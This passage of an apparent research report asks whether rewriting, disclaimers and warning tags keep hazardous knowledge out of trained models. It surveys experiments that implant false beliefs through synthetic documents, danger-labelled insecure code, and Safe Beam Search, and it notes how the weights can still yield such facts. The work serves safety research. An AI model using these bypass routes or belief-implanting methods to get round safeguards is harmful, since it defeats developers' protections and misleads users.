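The term I(K;R|D) is what the rewrite adds about K for someone who already has the original. It is zero if the rewriter worked from D alone. In that case, I(K;R) can't exceed I(K;D), because the last term can't be negative. The two are equal only when the rewrite keeps everything the original revealed about K.

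A language model, however, has its own memory of other texts. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the inequality to training pipelines with an outside source of information, such as a fixed teacher model. The same reasoning covers a rewriter with memory M:

I(K;R) ≤ I(K;D) + I(K;M|D).

The added term is the information about K that is in the rewriter's memory but not in the document. If a post lists only "some salt", a model trained on many recipes may write "10 g", and the rewrite contains more detail than the original. This risk is greatest for vague documents, and it probably grows with the rewriter's knowledge. A developer who switches to a stronger model for more fluent rewrites may also get more technical detail.

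Rewriters sometimes add material that the original page does not contain. *RePro* (2025) examines rewriting methods including *Recycling the Web*, which rewrites pages to improve their quality. One test page listed five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War. Rewriters without a reward for faithfulness added loosely related material, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

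Some of the details a rewriter adds are false. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes an audit of 501 medical texts and their rewrites. When the source was thin or noisy, the rewriter could invent a fluent clinical story. It also turned some cautious statements into confident ones, and once reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline. The bound allows for true information that comes from memory, but a developer would need to check the rewrites to know whether an added detail is true.

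The inequality also does not account for how much work a reader must do to extract a fact. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the inequality seems to imply that synthetic data is worthless, although such data improves models. To explain this, the paper proposes that computation can create usable information for a learner with limited computing power. A rewrite that spells out a terse procedure in plain steps might therefore teach a model more than the original, even if it adds no facts.

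*Recycling the Web* reports that adding rewritten pages to the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters raised its score on a set of world-knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%. The added pages also gave the model more text to learn from, so it's unclear from this result how much of the gain came from the rewriter's memory.

### Whether rewriters drop the details anyway

An advocate of rewriting could argue that rewriters are careless with detail, so they would drop much of a dangerous procedure whatever the prompt says. Some evidence supports this. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' descriptions of their illnesses in a clinical style. One kind of description shrank from 261 words to 174 and another from 301 to 167, although the models also added items that a clinical case "should" contain. The rewrite in the postcard example dropped the date. When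 Maini and colleagues added rewritten pages to their safest data, the model's score on trivia questions fell slightly, from 34.6% to 33.0%, which hints that the rewrites convey specific facts poorly. But the change is small, and the two models were trained on different mixtures of text.

Other rewriters keep much more of the original meaning. *AraDetox* (2026) pairs abusive Arabic posts with polite versions and compares their meanings using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. The average similarity was between 0.92 and 0.93, where identical texts would score 1. *Text Detoxification* (2025) contrasts one earlier system that kept little of the original meaning with another that kept most of it but left some of the abuse. Results from one rewriter are therefore a poor guide to how much another will keep.

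Some pipelines actively reward keeping the content. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, generate several rewrites of a hateful text and choose the one with the highest score:

score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and toxicity means offensive, hateful or biased language. The method works well for its purpose. Finetuning an older model, GPT2-XL, on the cleaned text reduced its chance of producing at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts from 42% to 18%. But a politely written weapons procedure has a toxicity close to 0, and an unchanged copy of it has a similarity of 1, so the copy gets almost the highest possible score. Removing a step would lower the similarity and make the rewrite less likely to be chosen.

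A developer who relies on such omissions has to measure how consistently they happen. Maini and colleagues instead publish counts of harmful phrases in 14 categories, and find far fewer of them after rewriting. The weapons phrases include "nuclear weapon" and "mass destruction". A history of the Cold War would contain these many times, while a technical procedure might contain hardly any phrase on the list.

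*DataOrchestra* (2026), a system for cleaning training data, prompts a model to compare each rewrite with its original. The model checks whether the rewrite dropped facts, numbers or reasoning steps, replaced them with a general summary, or added false information. The system treats lost content as a failure. A safety team could adapt this check to count the loss of a dangerous detail as a success. It could then report a leak rate, the share of rewrites that still contain a detail the rewriter was meant to omit.

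Even a low leak rate may not remove a fact from the corpus. Suppose a rewriter omits the amount of salt nine times out of ten, and 20 pages in the corpus give the same amount. If the rewrites are independent, the chance that all 20 omit it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On average, two pages would still contain it. A model might not retain a fact that appears so rarely, but many facts appear on far more than 20 pages.

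Different rewrites can also lose different details. In the bread example, the history lesson keeps the order of the steps and the critical review keeps the amounts of water and yeast. A model trained on both would lack only the amount of salt and the sign that the dough has risen enough. A developer therefore has to check which details survive across all the rewrites of a procedure, as well as how many survive in each.

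## Whether disclaimers and warning labels stop a model from learning a fact

Experiments with labeled text suggest that a model usually learns a fact even when a warning accompanies it, though the warning can affect when the model brings up the subject and what it says about it. Adding a warning to a bread recipe doesn't remove the 10 g of salt from the ingredients, but it could still offer protection if it changed how much a model learned from the recipe during training. Rewriting relies partly on this possibility, since Maini and colleagues designed their prompts to have rewriters put explicit disclaimers before sensitive ideas.

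### What the training loss rewards

The loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicted a text. Training adjusts the weights to reduce it:

loss = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens).

The sum runs over every token in the text. Take the text "Never try this recipe, because ovens cause burns. Add 10 g of salt." Its loss splits into two parts:

loss = −log p(warning) − log p(recipe | warning).

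In the second part, the model predicts the recipe with the warning as context, but the token "10" still adds its own term to the loss. If the model gives "10" a probability of 5%, that term is about 3.0 (using natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 50% cuts it to about 0.7.

The model gives a score to every possible next token and computes the tokens' probabilities from these scores. A training step raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability before the step, so the score stays the same only if p was already 1. A warning could bring p to 1 for the amount of salt by stating the amount, but then the model would train on the fact in the warning instead.

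A lower loss on this text doesn't prove that the model can use the fact elsewhere. Training raises the probability of "10" after the warning, but a baker would ask an ordinary question, such as how much salt goes into bread. A network could in principle learn the amount only in the context of a warning, but the loss doesn't reward this separation. It penalizes a high probability of "10" after an ordinary question only if the corpus contains ordinary text with a different answer. Experiments are needed to measure how far the learning carries over.

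### Labels that dispute a fact and labels that don't

A warning label can make very different claims about the text it accompanies:

| Label | Example | Bearing on the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood label | "The recipe below is wrong." | Denies that it works |
| Source label | "This recipe comes from an unreliable website." | Casts doubt on it |
| Danger label | "Never try this recipe, because ovens cause burns." | Does not dispute it |

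Rewrites of hazardous text would mostly label it as dangerous. Such labels may imply that the text is accurate, because instructions that don't work wouldn't need a warning. Most of the relevant experiments use labels that call a text false or identify its source, so their results apply to danger labels only by inference.

Discounting text labeled as false should help a model predict the rest of its corpus, because false claims conflict with other documents. Discounting text based on a source label should also help if the source is often wrong. But a dangerous recipe that works agrees with other texts about baking, so discounting it doesn't improve the model's predictions. If labels that dispute a fact do little to stop a model from learning it, a danger label should do even less.

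This reasoning could fail if a model treats text labeled as dangerous as a separate kind of text, like fiction, and keeps what it learns there out of its ordinary answers. The experiments below test both this possibility and the premise about disputed facts.

### Disclaimers on invented facts

The most detailed evidence on falsehood labels comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which used synthetic document finetuning. In this method, researchers describe a world in which an invented claim is true, and a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers then train a second model on these documents as if they were additional pretraining text.

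The researchers chose 24 invented claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Some were plausible news events, others were subtle technical errors, and the most egregious contradicted basic knowledge (for example, that gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each claim, they usually finetuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight assistant, on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

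Slocum and colleagues say a model believes a claim when it treats the claim much as it treats knowledge from pretraining. In some tests, they ask the model direct questions. In a harder test, the model reads full descriptions of the true and false versions and has to choose between them. They also give it practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

Without disclaimers, the method implanted most of the claims. The models used the false temperature in related tasks and defended it in arguments with another model. Telling a model that it had just been finetuned on something false and asking it to answer from first principles only slightly reduced its agreement with the claims. The models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the synthetic documents were in English.

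The researchers then repeated the training with disclaimers at the top of every document. One disclaimer said the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the invented world and identified which parts were untrue. A third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

These disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Similar labels in synthetic conversations had the same result. The models probably understood the disclaimers, since they easily recognized that the documents were false when the researchers asked directly whether they were trustworthy. Either the models didn't apply this ability during training, or they applied it and absorbed the content anyway.

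This supports the argument's premise fairly well. A plain statement that a text is false should be the clearest reason to discount it, yet it did not stop models from learning claims that were merely plausible. A working procedure in a scientific document is usually both plausible and true, so models should learn it at least as easily.

The amount of training is one reason for caution. Without disclaimers, models typically began to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A label that halved what the model learned from each document might make little difference after 40,000 documents, but it could determine whether the model retains a procedure that appears in only a few.

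An attacker also doesn't need the model to believe a claim, only to repeat it. A model that answers, "Bake the cake at 350°F, although some sources recommend 450°F," rejects the false temperature but can still repeat it. Even the disclaimers that reduced belief in egregious claims may therefore have left those claims in the weights.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) gives direct evidence that teaching a model to give a different answer doesn't necessarily erase the original fact. Researchers finetuned versions of Qwen 3.6-27B to assert false facts without admitting that they were false. All the models asserted the false facts on new questions, but internally they differed in how strongly they still favored the true fact over the false one.

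### Unreliable sources

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a source's apparent credibility matters. They revised the synthetic documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, fictional but believable, or missing. These changes made no difference to how well the models learned the claims. But replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, especially the one comparing the true and false descriptions, which are highly technical.

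Revising the documents into everyday language reduced the models' belief, but Slocum and colleagues can't tell exactly which change was responsible. The revision changed more than the tone, and it often made the documents more generic. If the simpler documents contained less technical detail, the effect would come from omitting that detail, not from making the source less credible. The result therefore doesn't clearly support rewriting with Maini and colleagues' published templates, which are for middle school students.

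An earlier paper, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), found that models can learn to discount an unreliable source. The researchers finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about famous people, replacing each name with a random string, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training texts contained questions and answers about "xyz", while others defined who "xyz" was.

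Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. After one tag, the definition always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and after the other it never did. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, again with both tags but without questions and answers. When they tested it on the new aliases, it did better on those defined with the reliable tag.

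The tags had no meaning before this training, so the model must have learned from the data which tag to rely on. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, in which ordinary training changes how much a model later absorbs from different kinds of text. The training losses for the two kinds of definition were essentially identical, yet the model was better at using one kind to answer questions. The loss on a labeled text therefore isn't enough to predict how much of its content the model will use elsewhere.

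The effect was small, however, and the model still absorbed some of the unreliable definitions. In the first stage of training, it did slightly worse on questions about aliases with misleading definitions than on those about aliases with no definition. The tags were also far more consistent than most labels on the internet. When the researchers made both tags equally reliable, the model stopped distinguishing between them.

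Two differences between the experiments may reconcile this result with the failure of credibility cues in *Believe It or Not*. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model repeated evidence that one tag predicted wrong answers. Slocum and colleagues changed the names in documents that all supported the same claim, without giving the model new evidence that those names were unreliable. They also used far more documents per fact, which could have hidden a small effect. A source label may therefore reduce learning somewhat if the rest of the corpus consistently confirms that the source is unreliable.

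The same mechanism could instead lead a model to learn more from text with a danger label. Warnings often accompany accurate instructions, as in an oven manual. If the labeled procedures agree with the rest of the corpus, the model may come to treat the label as a sign of useful content. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a related result by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who found that models answered questions about useful documents better if those documents began with a fixed string. Neither study tested danger labels, but both give some reason to doubt that such labels would teach a model to ignore accurate text.

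### Instructions to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one type of instruction that prevented learning. They trained the model on synthetic conversations that began with a description of the false facts and an instruction to pretend, during the conversation, that they were true. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer treated any of the claims as true.

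They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers, which is what an advocate of warning labels would hope for. The instruction worked this well only in conversations, though. With a similar instruction at the top of documents, the model still learned some of the claims, although it rejected the egregious ones and did much worse on the harder comparison test.

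The training loss suggests another explanation. The conversations began with the false facts, so the model could predict much of the later text by copying from the beginning. It probably already assigned high probability to many of the tokens that stated the facts, so training on those tokens would have changed the weights little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longest disclaimer also summarized the claims and did not prevent learning.

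*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives some indirect support for the copying explanation. It describes finetuning models on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document's fact stated in a tag at the start. The models learned to use new facts from the prompt, coming close to models with separately implanted facts on some tests and falling short on others. Putting a fact in front of a document can therefore teach a model to rely on its prompt.

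Under either explanation, pretending is not a promising safeguard for hazardous text. Pretraining text consists mostly of documents, where the instruction was less effective. A developer who used the conversation format would also have to put the dangerous facts in the instruction. The test questions came after the pretense was removed, so the results don't show that the model had lost the information, and a malicious user could ask it to play the role again.

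### How models handle negation

A falsehood label works only if the word "false" or "not" affects the model's later answers. In *Represented but misread* (2026), Laubrock compared six base models with the assistants made from them. One task was to judge whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in Spain." He also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct judgment from a model's internal activity.

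The probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, but further training to turn them into assistants corrected this. A model can therefore represent whether a negated statement is true without using that information in its answer.

Assistants still make mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after checking that a model could answer the ordinary version. The models repeated the original answer, here Madrid, in 37% to 71% of cases, and did so more often when they were more confident of it. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two commercial models in the study, repeated the original answer in about 40% of cases.

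Both studies tested negation in prompts, so they don't directly show how a model learns from a training document that denies a claim. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on definitions containing either "is" or "is not". The model did better with the "is" definitions when asked for the person's name, but not when asked about details such as where the person had lived. Negation in training text may therefore have some effect, but it isn't a dependable way to keep a model from learning a fact.

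### A direct test of danger labels

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) comes closest to testing danger labels directly. Enkhbayar finetuned a 3-billion-parameter model on a mix of secure code and code with security weaknesses. One version presented the insecure code as a correct solution, and another attached warnings such as "do not use". He then gave the model ordinary programming requests and counted how often it wrote insecure code.

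| Training text | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No finetuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of weaknesses without the code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings had little effect, far less than leaving out the code. Every output from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning, so in this sense the model did learn the two together. But an ordinary request was enough to make it produce both.

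The study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. All six rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, so it may have used only 30 outputs per condition, and the gap between 83.3% and 76.7% would then be two outputs. Enkhbayar also measured what the model tended to write, and the model may have learned about many of these weaknesses before finetuning. The rate fell to 0% when he told the model that its training might be compromised, so this behavior depends heavily on the prompt.

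Enkhbayar also tested whether another small model represents insecure code differently when it comes with a warning. He trained a probe on outputs that gave the insecure code directly. The probe identified insecure code just as confidently in outputs with warnings, which suggests that the model represents the code similarly with or without them. These results support the view that a danger label leaves the technical content available, though they come from one researcher, small models and a single subject.

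### Harmfulness tags

Maini and colleagues labeled dangerous text more systematically, by inserting warning tokens into flagged pages. They hoped the tokens would help the model represent safe and unsafe text separately. But during training the model still learns to predict the flagged text, including any quantities and steps it contains.

Safe Beam Search, a decoding method (a procedure for choosing the model's output), uses these tokens. It keeps several partial answers, extends each with several likely next tokens, and calculates how probable the warning token would be after each extension. It then drops the half most likely to be followed by the warning token and keeps the most probable answers from the rest.

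Suppose someone asks how to open a neighbor's lock. The model gives "Insert" a 50% probability as the first word and "Call", as in "Call a locksmith", 15%. If the warning token is much more probable after "Insert", the program drops that word and continues with "Call". But the weights haven't changed, so the model still gives "Insert" the highest probability. Anyone who has the weights can use an ordinary decoding method instead.

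The program also compares the candidate answers only with each other and always drops half of them, even if all are harmless. If all of them contain dangerous instructions, half still remain.

The tags can still improve behavior, and early exposure to them made the safeguard last longer. After finetuning on school mathematics, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model that had seen the tags during pretraining and about 30% for a model that had seen them only during instruction tuning. Maini and colleagues argue that "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that later safety training redirects or suppresses harmful capabilities without removing them. Their tags also change behavior without removing capabilities.

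Slocum and colleagues put the same short marker before every synthetic document and excluded the marker from the loss. Their models then brought up the implanted claims less often in unrelated conversations, but still gave the implanted answers when asked about the claims directly. A marker may thus stop a model from volunteering a fact, but an attacker can still get the fact by asking for it.

### From finetuning to pretraining

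Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on a large amount of text about one claim. For example, 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each add up to about 20 million tokens on the temperature for baking cakes. A dangerous procedure in a pretraining corpus might appear on only a handful of pages among billions, so much of what the model learns from each page could fade before the procedure appears again in training.

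When trained without the marker and the ordinary web pages, Slocum and colleagues' models sometimes mentioned the implanted claims in answers to distantly related questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that comparing a model's internal activity before and after such narrow finetuning reveals what the training was about. These models may therefore recall a fact more easily than a model would after ordinary pretraining.

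The models had also been fully trained as assistants before the experiments began, so they already knew what a disclaimer means, but disclaimers still had little effect on plausible claims. A network at the start of pretraining can't yet interpret a warning, so labels may be even less effective then. Later in pretraining, repeated exposure to labeled text could teach the model to treat that text differently, as in the experiments on implicit meta-learning.

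Using larger models might not solve the problem. Slocum and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that larger models distinguished more between reliable and unreliable tags. Scale could therefore make models better at both learning a labeled fact and using the label.

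The invented facts also differ from hazardous procedures. Most are claims about events or single technical points, whereas a procedure requires a model to remember several details in the right order. A model might learn each detail less reliably from a few pages. But the invented facts conflicted with what the model already knew, while a true procedure would fit with related knowledge from the rest of the corpus.

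A more direct test would pretrain two models on the same corpus, but add danger labels to a set of harmless procedures in only one model's copy. Researchers could vary how many documents describe each procedure, then ask both models about the procedures in ordinary language. If labels reduce what a model learns from each document, the difference between the models should be easiest to see for the procedures that appear in the fewest documents.

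## Why paraphrases can teach a fact better than the original text

A rewrite changes a document's wording as well as its framing, and new wording can make a fact easier for a model to recall. A model trained on one repeated sentence about a fact may learn to recite the sentence but still fail to answer a question about the fact. It is more likely to answer correctly if the corpus states the fact in several ways. Developers now use this effect deliberately to teach models factual and professional knowledge, a technique researchers call knowledge augmentation. Rewriting for safety also rewords text, so it may make any dangerous details the rewriter keeps easier for the model to recall.

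### How repetition can leave a fact hard to reach

Suppose every copy of the bread recipe reads "Mix 500 g of flour with 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 7 g of dried yeast." Training on these copies raises the probability

P("10 g" | "Mix 500 g of flour with 350 g of water,").

A baker who asks about salt needs a different probability to be high:

P("10 g" | "How much salt goes into a loaf?").

The model can predict the repeated sentence perfectly by learning that "10 g" comes after "350 g of water". This shortcut doesn't help it answer the baker's question, which doesn't mention water. But suppose one text starts with the salt, another gives the amount in reply to a complaint about bland bread, and a third lists the ingredients by weight. The words before "10 g" now have little in common except bread and salt, so the model predicts all three texts best if it links the amount to salt in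 bread.

Repeating the same sentence also has diminishing returns, because a training step changes the model less when the correct token is already probable. Once the model gives "10" a probability of 99% in the familiar sentence, the factor 1 − p is 0.01. In a new sentence where the probability is still 20%, the factor is 0.8, or 80 times larger.

### The biography experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). The researchers invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. A program wrote each person a six-sentence biography, one sentence per attribute, and the researchers pretrained small models on these biographies alone.

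They then finetuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, so that the models learned what a question looks like. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half. The models had been trained on those people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

With one biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters went through the whole set 540 times. It could then predict the start of each attribute in the text more than 99% of the time, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem. Changing the biographies did:

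| Biographies for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences, in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was right nearly 100% of the time. The model apparently inferred the employer from the combination of earlier details, such as birthday and university. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers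 could read almost every attribute as soon as the person's name had appeared. A question usually contains the name and little else, so only the second model had stored the facts in a form it could use to answer questions.

The problem is smaller for a commercial model than these results suggest. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even though each person had only one biography. Rewording some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies stayed the same, which suggests that rewriting some documents could make facts in other documents easier to extract. Ordinary web text contains many questions and heavily discussed subjects, so a commercial model can probably recall a fact that appears in only one wording more than 9.7% of the time.

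Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers rewrite rare but important training data. They say a small model can do this without knowing the subject, since even shuffling sentences helps.

### From paraphrases to new kinds of document

The facts in a procedure or an argument are connected, unlike those in a biography. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tested longer material, using 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They had Llama 3 8B answer 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the texts without access to them. It got 39.49% right before any further training, and slightly less after training on the original texts.

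The researchers then had GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in each text and write about how pairs and triples of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the originals had, and training on them raised the score to 56.22%. Without this training, the model scored 60.35% when given relevant passages at test time, so training on the synthetic text gave about 80% of the improvement that the passages did.

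Simple paraphrasing helped much less. The researchers also had GPT-4 rephrase the texts repeatedly with three fixed prompts, but stopped at 38 million tokens because the score was rising so slowly. They conclude that repeated rewording doesn't provide enough variety.

Their mathematical explanation treats knowledge as a network of links between things. If a text connects A with B in one place and B with C in another, a model trained on it may learn both links but miss the one between A and C. A synthetic text about A and C states the missing link. After t synthetic texts, the share of all possible links that the model has learned is roughly

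p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)ᵗ).

Here p is the share of links that the source states directly, and C depends on how many more a reader could work out from them. The sum divides these further links into groups, where group k contains a share μ(k) of them and a new text covers each link in it with probability a_k. If every further link had a 1% chance per text, the model would learn about 63% of them after 100 texts and 99% after 500. Links that don't follow from the source would never appear, however many texts the developer generated.

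Later work uses a wider range of formats. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) treats paraphrasing as one of several study strategies, alongside writing questions and drawing concept maps. Researchers who want a model to learn invented facts now often vary the training texts from the start. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), for example, describes generating 200 to 300 short texts about each invented subject in each language, such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies.

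Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison of formats in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. They collected 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent for their models to have seen. They then had language models write paraphrases of each document, a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. In one experiment, they resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model and added different mixtures of these texts, keeping the number of tokens about the documents the same in every mixture.

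| Added text | Factual questions | Inference questions | Log-probability of exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.3 |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.0 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.3 |
| Originals, paraphrases and new formats | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.6 |
| New formats only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −12.0 |

The first two columns of results come from multiple-choice questions. The last column scores how much probability the model gave the answer at the end of a sentence that closely followed the original document, and a score closer to zero is better. In this experiment, paraphrases gave almost no gain over repetition, but blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers improved the multiple-choice scores, even though they contained the target answers less often than the originals did.

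Lee and colleagues also found that paraphrasing helped only with small batches. A batch is the set of texts a model processes before each update of its weights, and full-scale pretraining uses very large ones. Batch size may explain why Chang and colleagues, who inserted invented facts into ordinary pretraining, disagreed with Allen-Zhu and Li about how much paraphrasing helps. The benefit of new formats was negligible in a model with 1 billion parameters but appeared at 7 billion and grew with size, up to 32 billion. Experiments on small models may therefore understate the benefit of new formats in a commercial model.

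### How developers use rephrasing

Commercial developers have adopted the method. *Kimi K2* (2025) is the technical report on a 1-trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) reports that Moonshot rewrote knowledge-rich passages in different styles and from different perspectives while preserving their meaning. In an early test, training once on each of ten rephrasings gave 28.94% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 23.76% for training ten times on the original text. In the final training run, Moonshot rephrased this material at most twice, according to the blog post *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025).

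A newer report from the Russian company Yandex, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), gives more detail about what worked. Yandex's researchers chose encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to an internal test and had a model rewrite them. Given a plain statement that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703, for example, a model might write a tour guide's remark on a riverboat or an entry in an old chronicle. A model trained on repeated copies of the original pages scored 59.5% on the test. Compared with that score, training on the rewrites alone was 2.3 percentage points better, training on both originals and rewrites was 4.6 points better, and adding questions and answers to that combination made it 6.9 points better.

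The gains did not carry over easily to full-scale training. Several rewriting methods stopped helping when the researchers combined them or used more data. In longer runs on a much larger corpus, the expected improvement in factual knowledge did not appear. The researchers attribute this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the text. They then rewrote about 30% of their factual web documents, and a short training run with the new data raised the score on a harder test by about 3 points.

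Yandex researchers also rewrote medical publications as summaries, textbook chapters and conversations, including one in which doctors discuss iron-containing enzymes over coffee. Models trained on the rewritten publications scored substantially higher than models trained on the originals, although the result depended on which model did the rewriting.

The improvements in these reports are far smaller than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6% in the biography experiments. A model trained on ordinary web text may have already learned to answer questions about facts it has seen in only one form, which would explain the difference. A gain of a few points across millions of facts is still valuable to a developer. These results also suggest that varied wording moderately raises the chance that a model recalls a dangerous procedure, unless the procedure is so rare that the model would otherwise have stored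 it in a form it couldn't use to answer questions.

### Recalling a fact and using it

Variety seems to matter more when a model has to apply a fact. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in models by training them on synthetic documents. They tested the effect of variety by changing how many different prompts they used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of a single description of the invented world.

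The number of prompts made little difference when the researchers asked the model about a claim directly. A model trained only on paraphrases could give the false temperature for baking cakes about as reliably as one trained on many kinds of document. But training on more varied documents considerably improved performance on tests of indirect use. In one such test, the model has to estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out at the higher temperature.

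*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models trained on either repeated statements of a fact or a mix of restatements, questions and implications. Longer training on repeated statements kept accuracy high on direct and reworded questions but did not consistently help the models apply the fact or combine it with others. Training on varied questions helped models use the fact flexibly, even when the training data contained no examples of applying it.

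This difference matters for uplift because attackers would need help adapting a procedure to their equipment or finding out why it went wrong. Similarly, a baker whose loaf has failed needs to work out whether the salt contributed, which takes more than recalling that the recipe calls for 10 g. A corpus of varied lessons and conversations could therefore make a model more useful to attackers than its score on direct questions suggests.

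Variety is not always necessary, however. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on fewer documents, repeating them more often to keep the number of training steps the same. For the more plausible claims, they could use far fewer documents without weakening the model's belief. For one egregious claim, cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%. A working procedure is plausible, so a model may learn it well from enough repetitions of the same text. Rewriting would then do less to help or hinder learning.

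### Safety rewriting as knowledge augmentation

Maini and colleagues' pipeline rewrites pages as textbook chapters and conversations. Lee and colleagues used similar formats to teach models new knowledge, as did Yandex. If the rewrite keeps the steps and quantities of a dangerous procedure, a model could plausibly learn them better from the rewrite than from the original manual.

This is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have compared how well models recall technical details after training on original and rewritten versions of hazardous text, or of proxy text. Yandex's medical result comes closest, since Rathi and Radford used medicine as their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. But Yandex chose its rewriting methods because they taught medicine well, whereas a safety team would at least try to leave out the most dangerous parts.

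A weak rewriter may not prevent the effect. Lee and colleagues found that the new formats helped regardless of the strength of the model that wrote them, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's advice that a small model is enough. In the medical experiments at Yandex, however, the choice of rewriter changed the results. On this evidence, the small rewriter that Maini and colleagues used could probably turn a clear procedure into text that teaches it well, but it might do worse with highly technical material.

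How much variety a safety rewrite adds also depends on how often the corpus repeats a procedure. Maini and colleagues' program picks one template for each page, so a procedure that appears on a single page gets one new wording in place of the old one. This augments the data only if the developer also keeps the original or rewrites the page several times. If many websites have copied the procedure, the program could turn one of several identical copies into a podcast, another into a textbook chapter and a third into a conversation. The same change from repetition to variety helped Moonshot's model answer factual questions.

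Paraphrasing could also weaken a protection that raw text sometimes offers by accident. In the biography experiments, when each biography had only one wording, finetuning the models on questions about half of the people did not let them answer questions about the rest. An attacker who finetunes an open-weight model could face the same obstacle with an obscure procedure that appears in only one wording. If the procedure has been rewritten in several ways, a short round of finetuning might be enough to extract it.

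### How a rewrite can teach less than the original

The same experiments also show how rewriting could reduce what a model learns. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the model trained only on new formats did best on multiple-choice questions but predicted the exact answers less well than the model trained on repeated originals (−12.0 against −10.0). Part of this gap may reflect unfamiliar phrasing, since the test sentences closely followed the originals. But a person carrying out a procedure needs the model to produce the right quantity without a list of options. Blog posts and lessons that explain a procedure well could still leave a model less certain of the quantities it requires.

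Vague writing also weakens learning. Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about an invented world. Their early documents mentioned the false claims only vaguely and sometimes contradicted that world. Stating the claims more directly and consistently made the models believe them considerably more, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less. A safety rewriter that replaces "10 g of salt" with "a little salt" makes the text vaguer instead.

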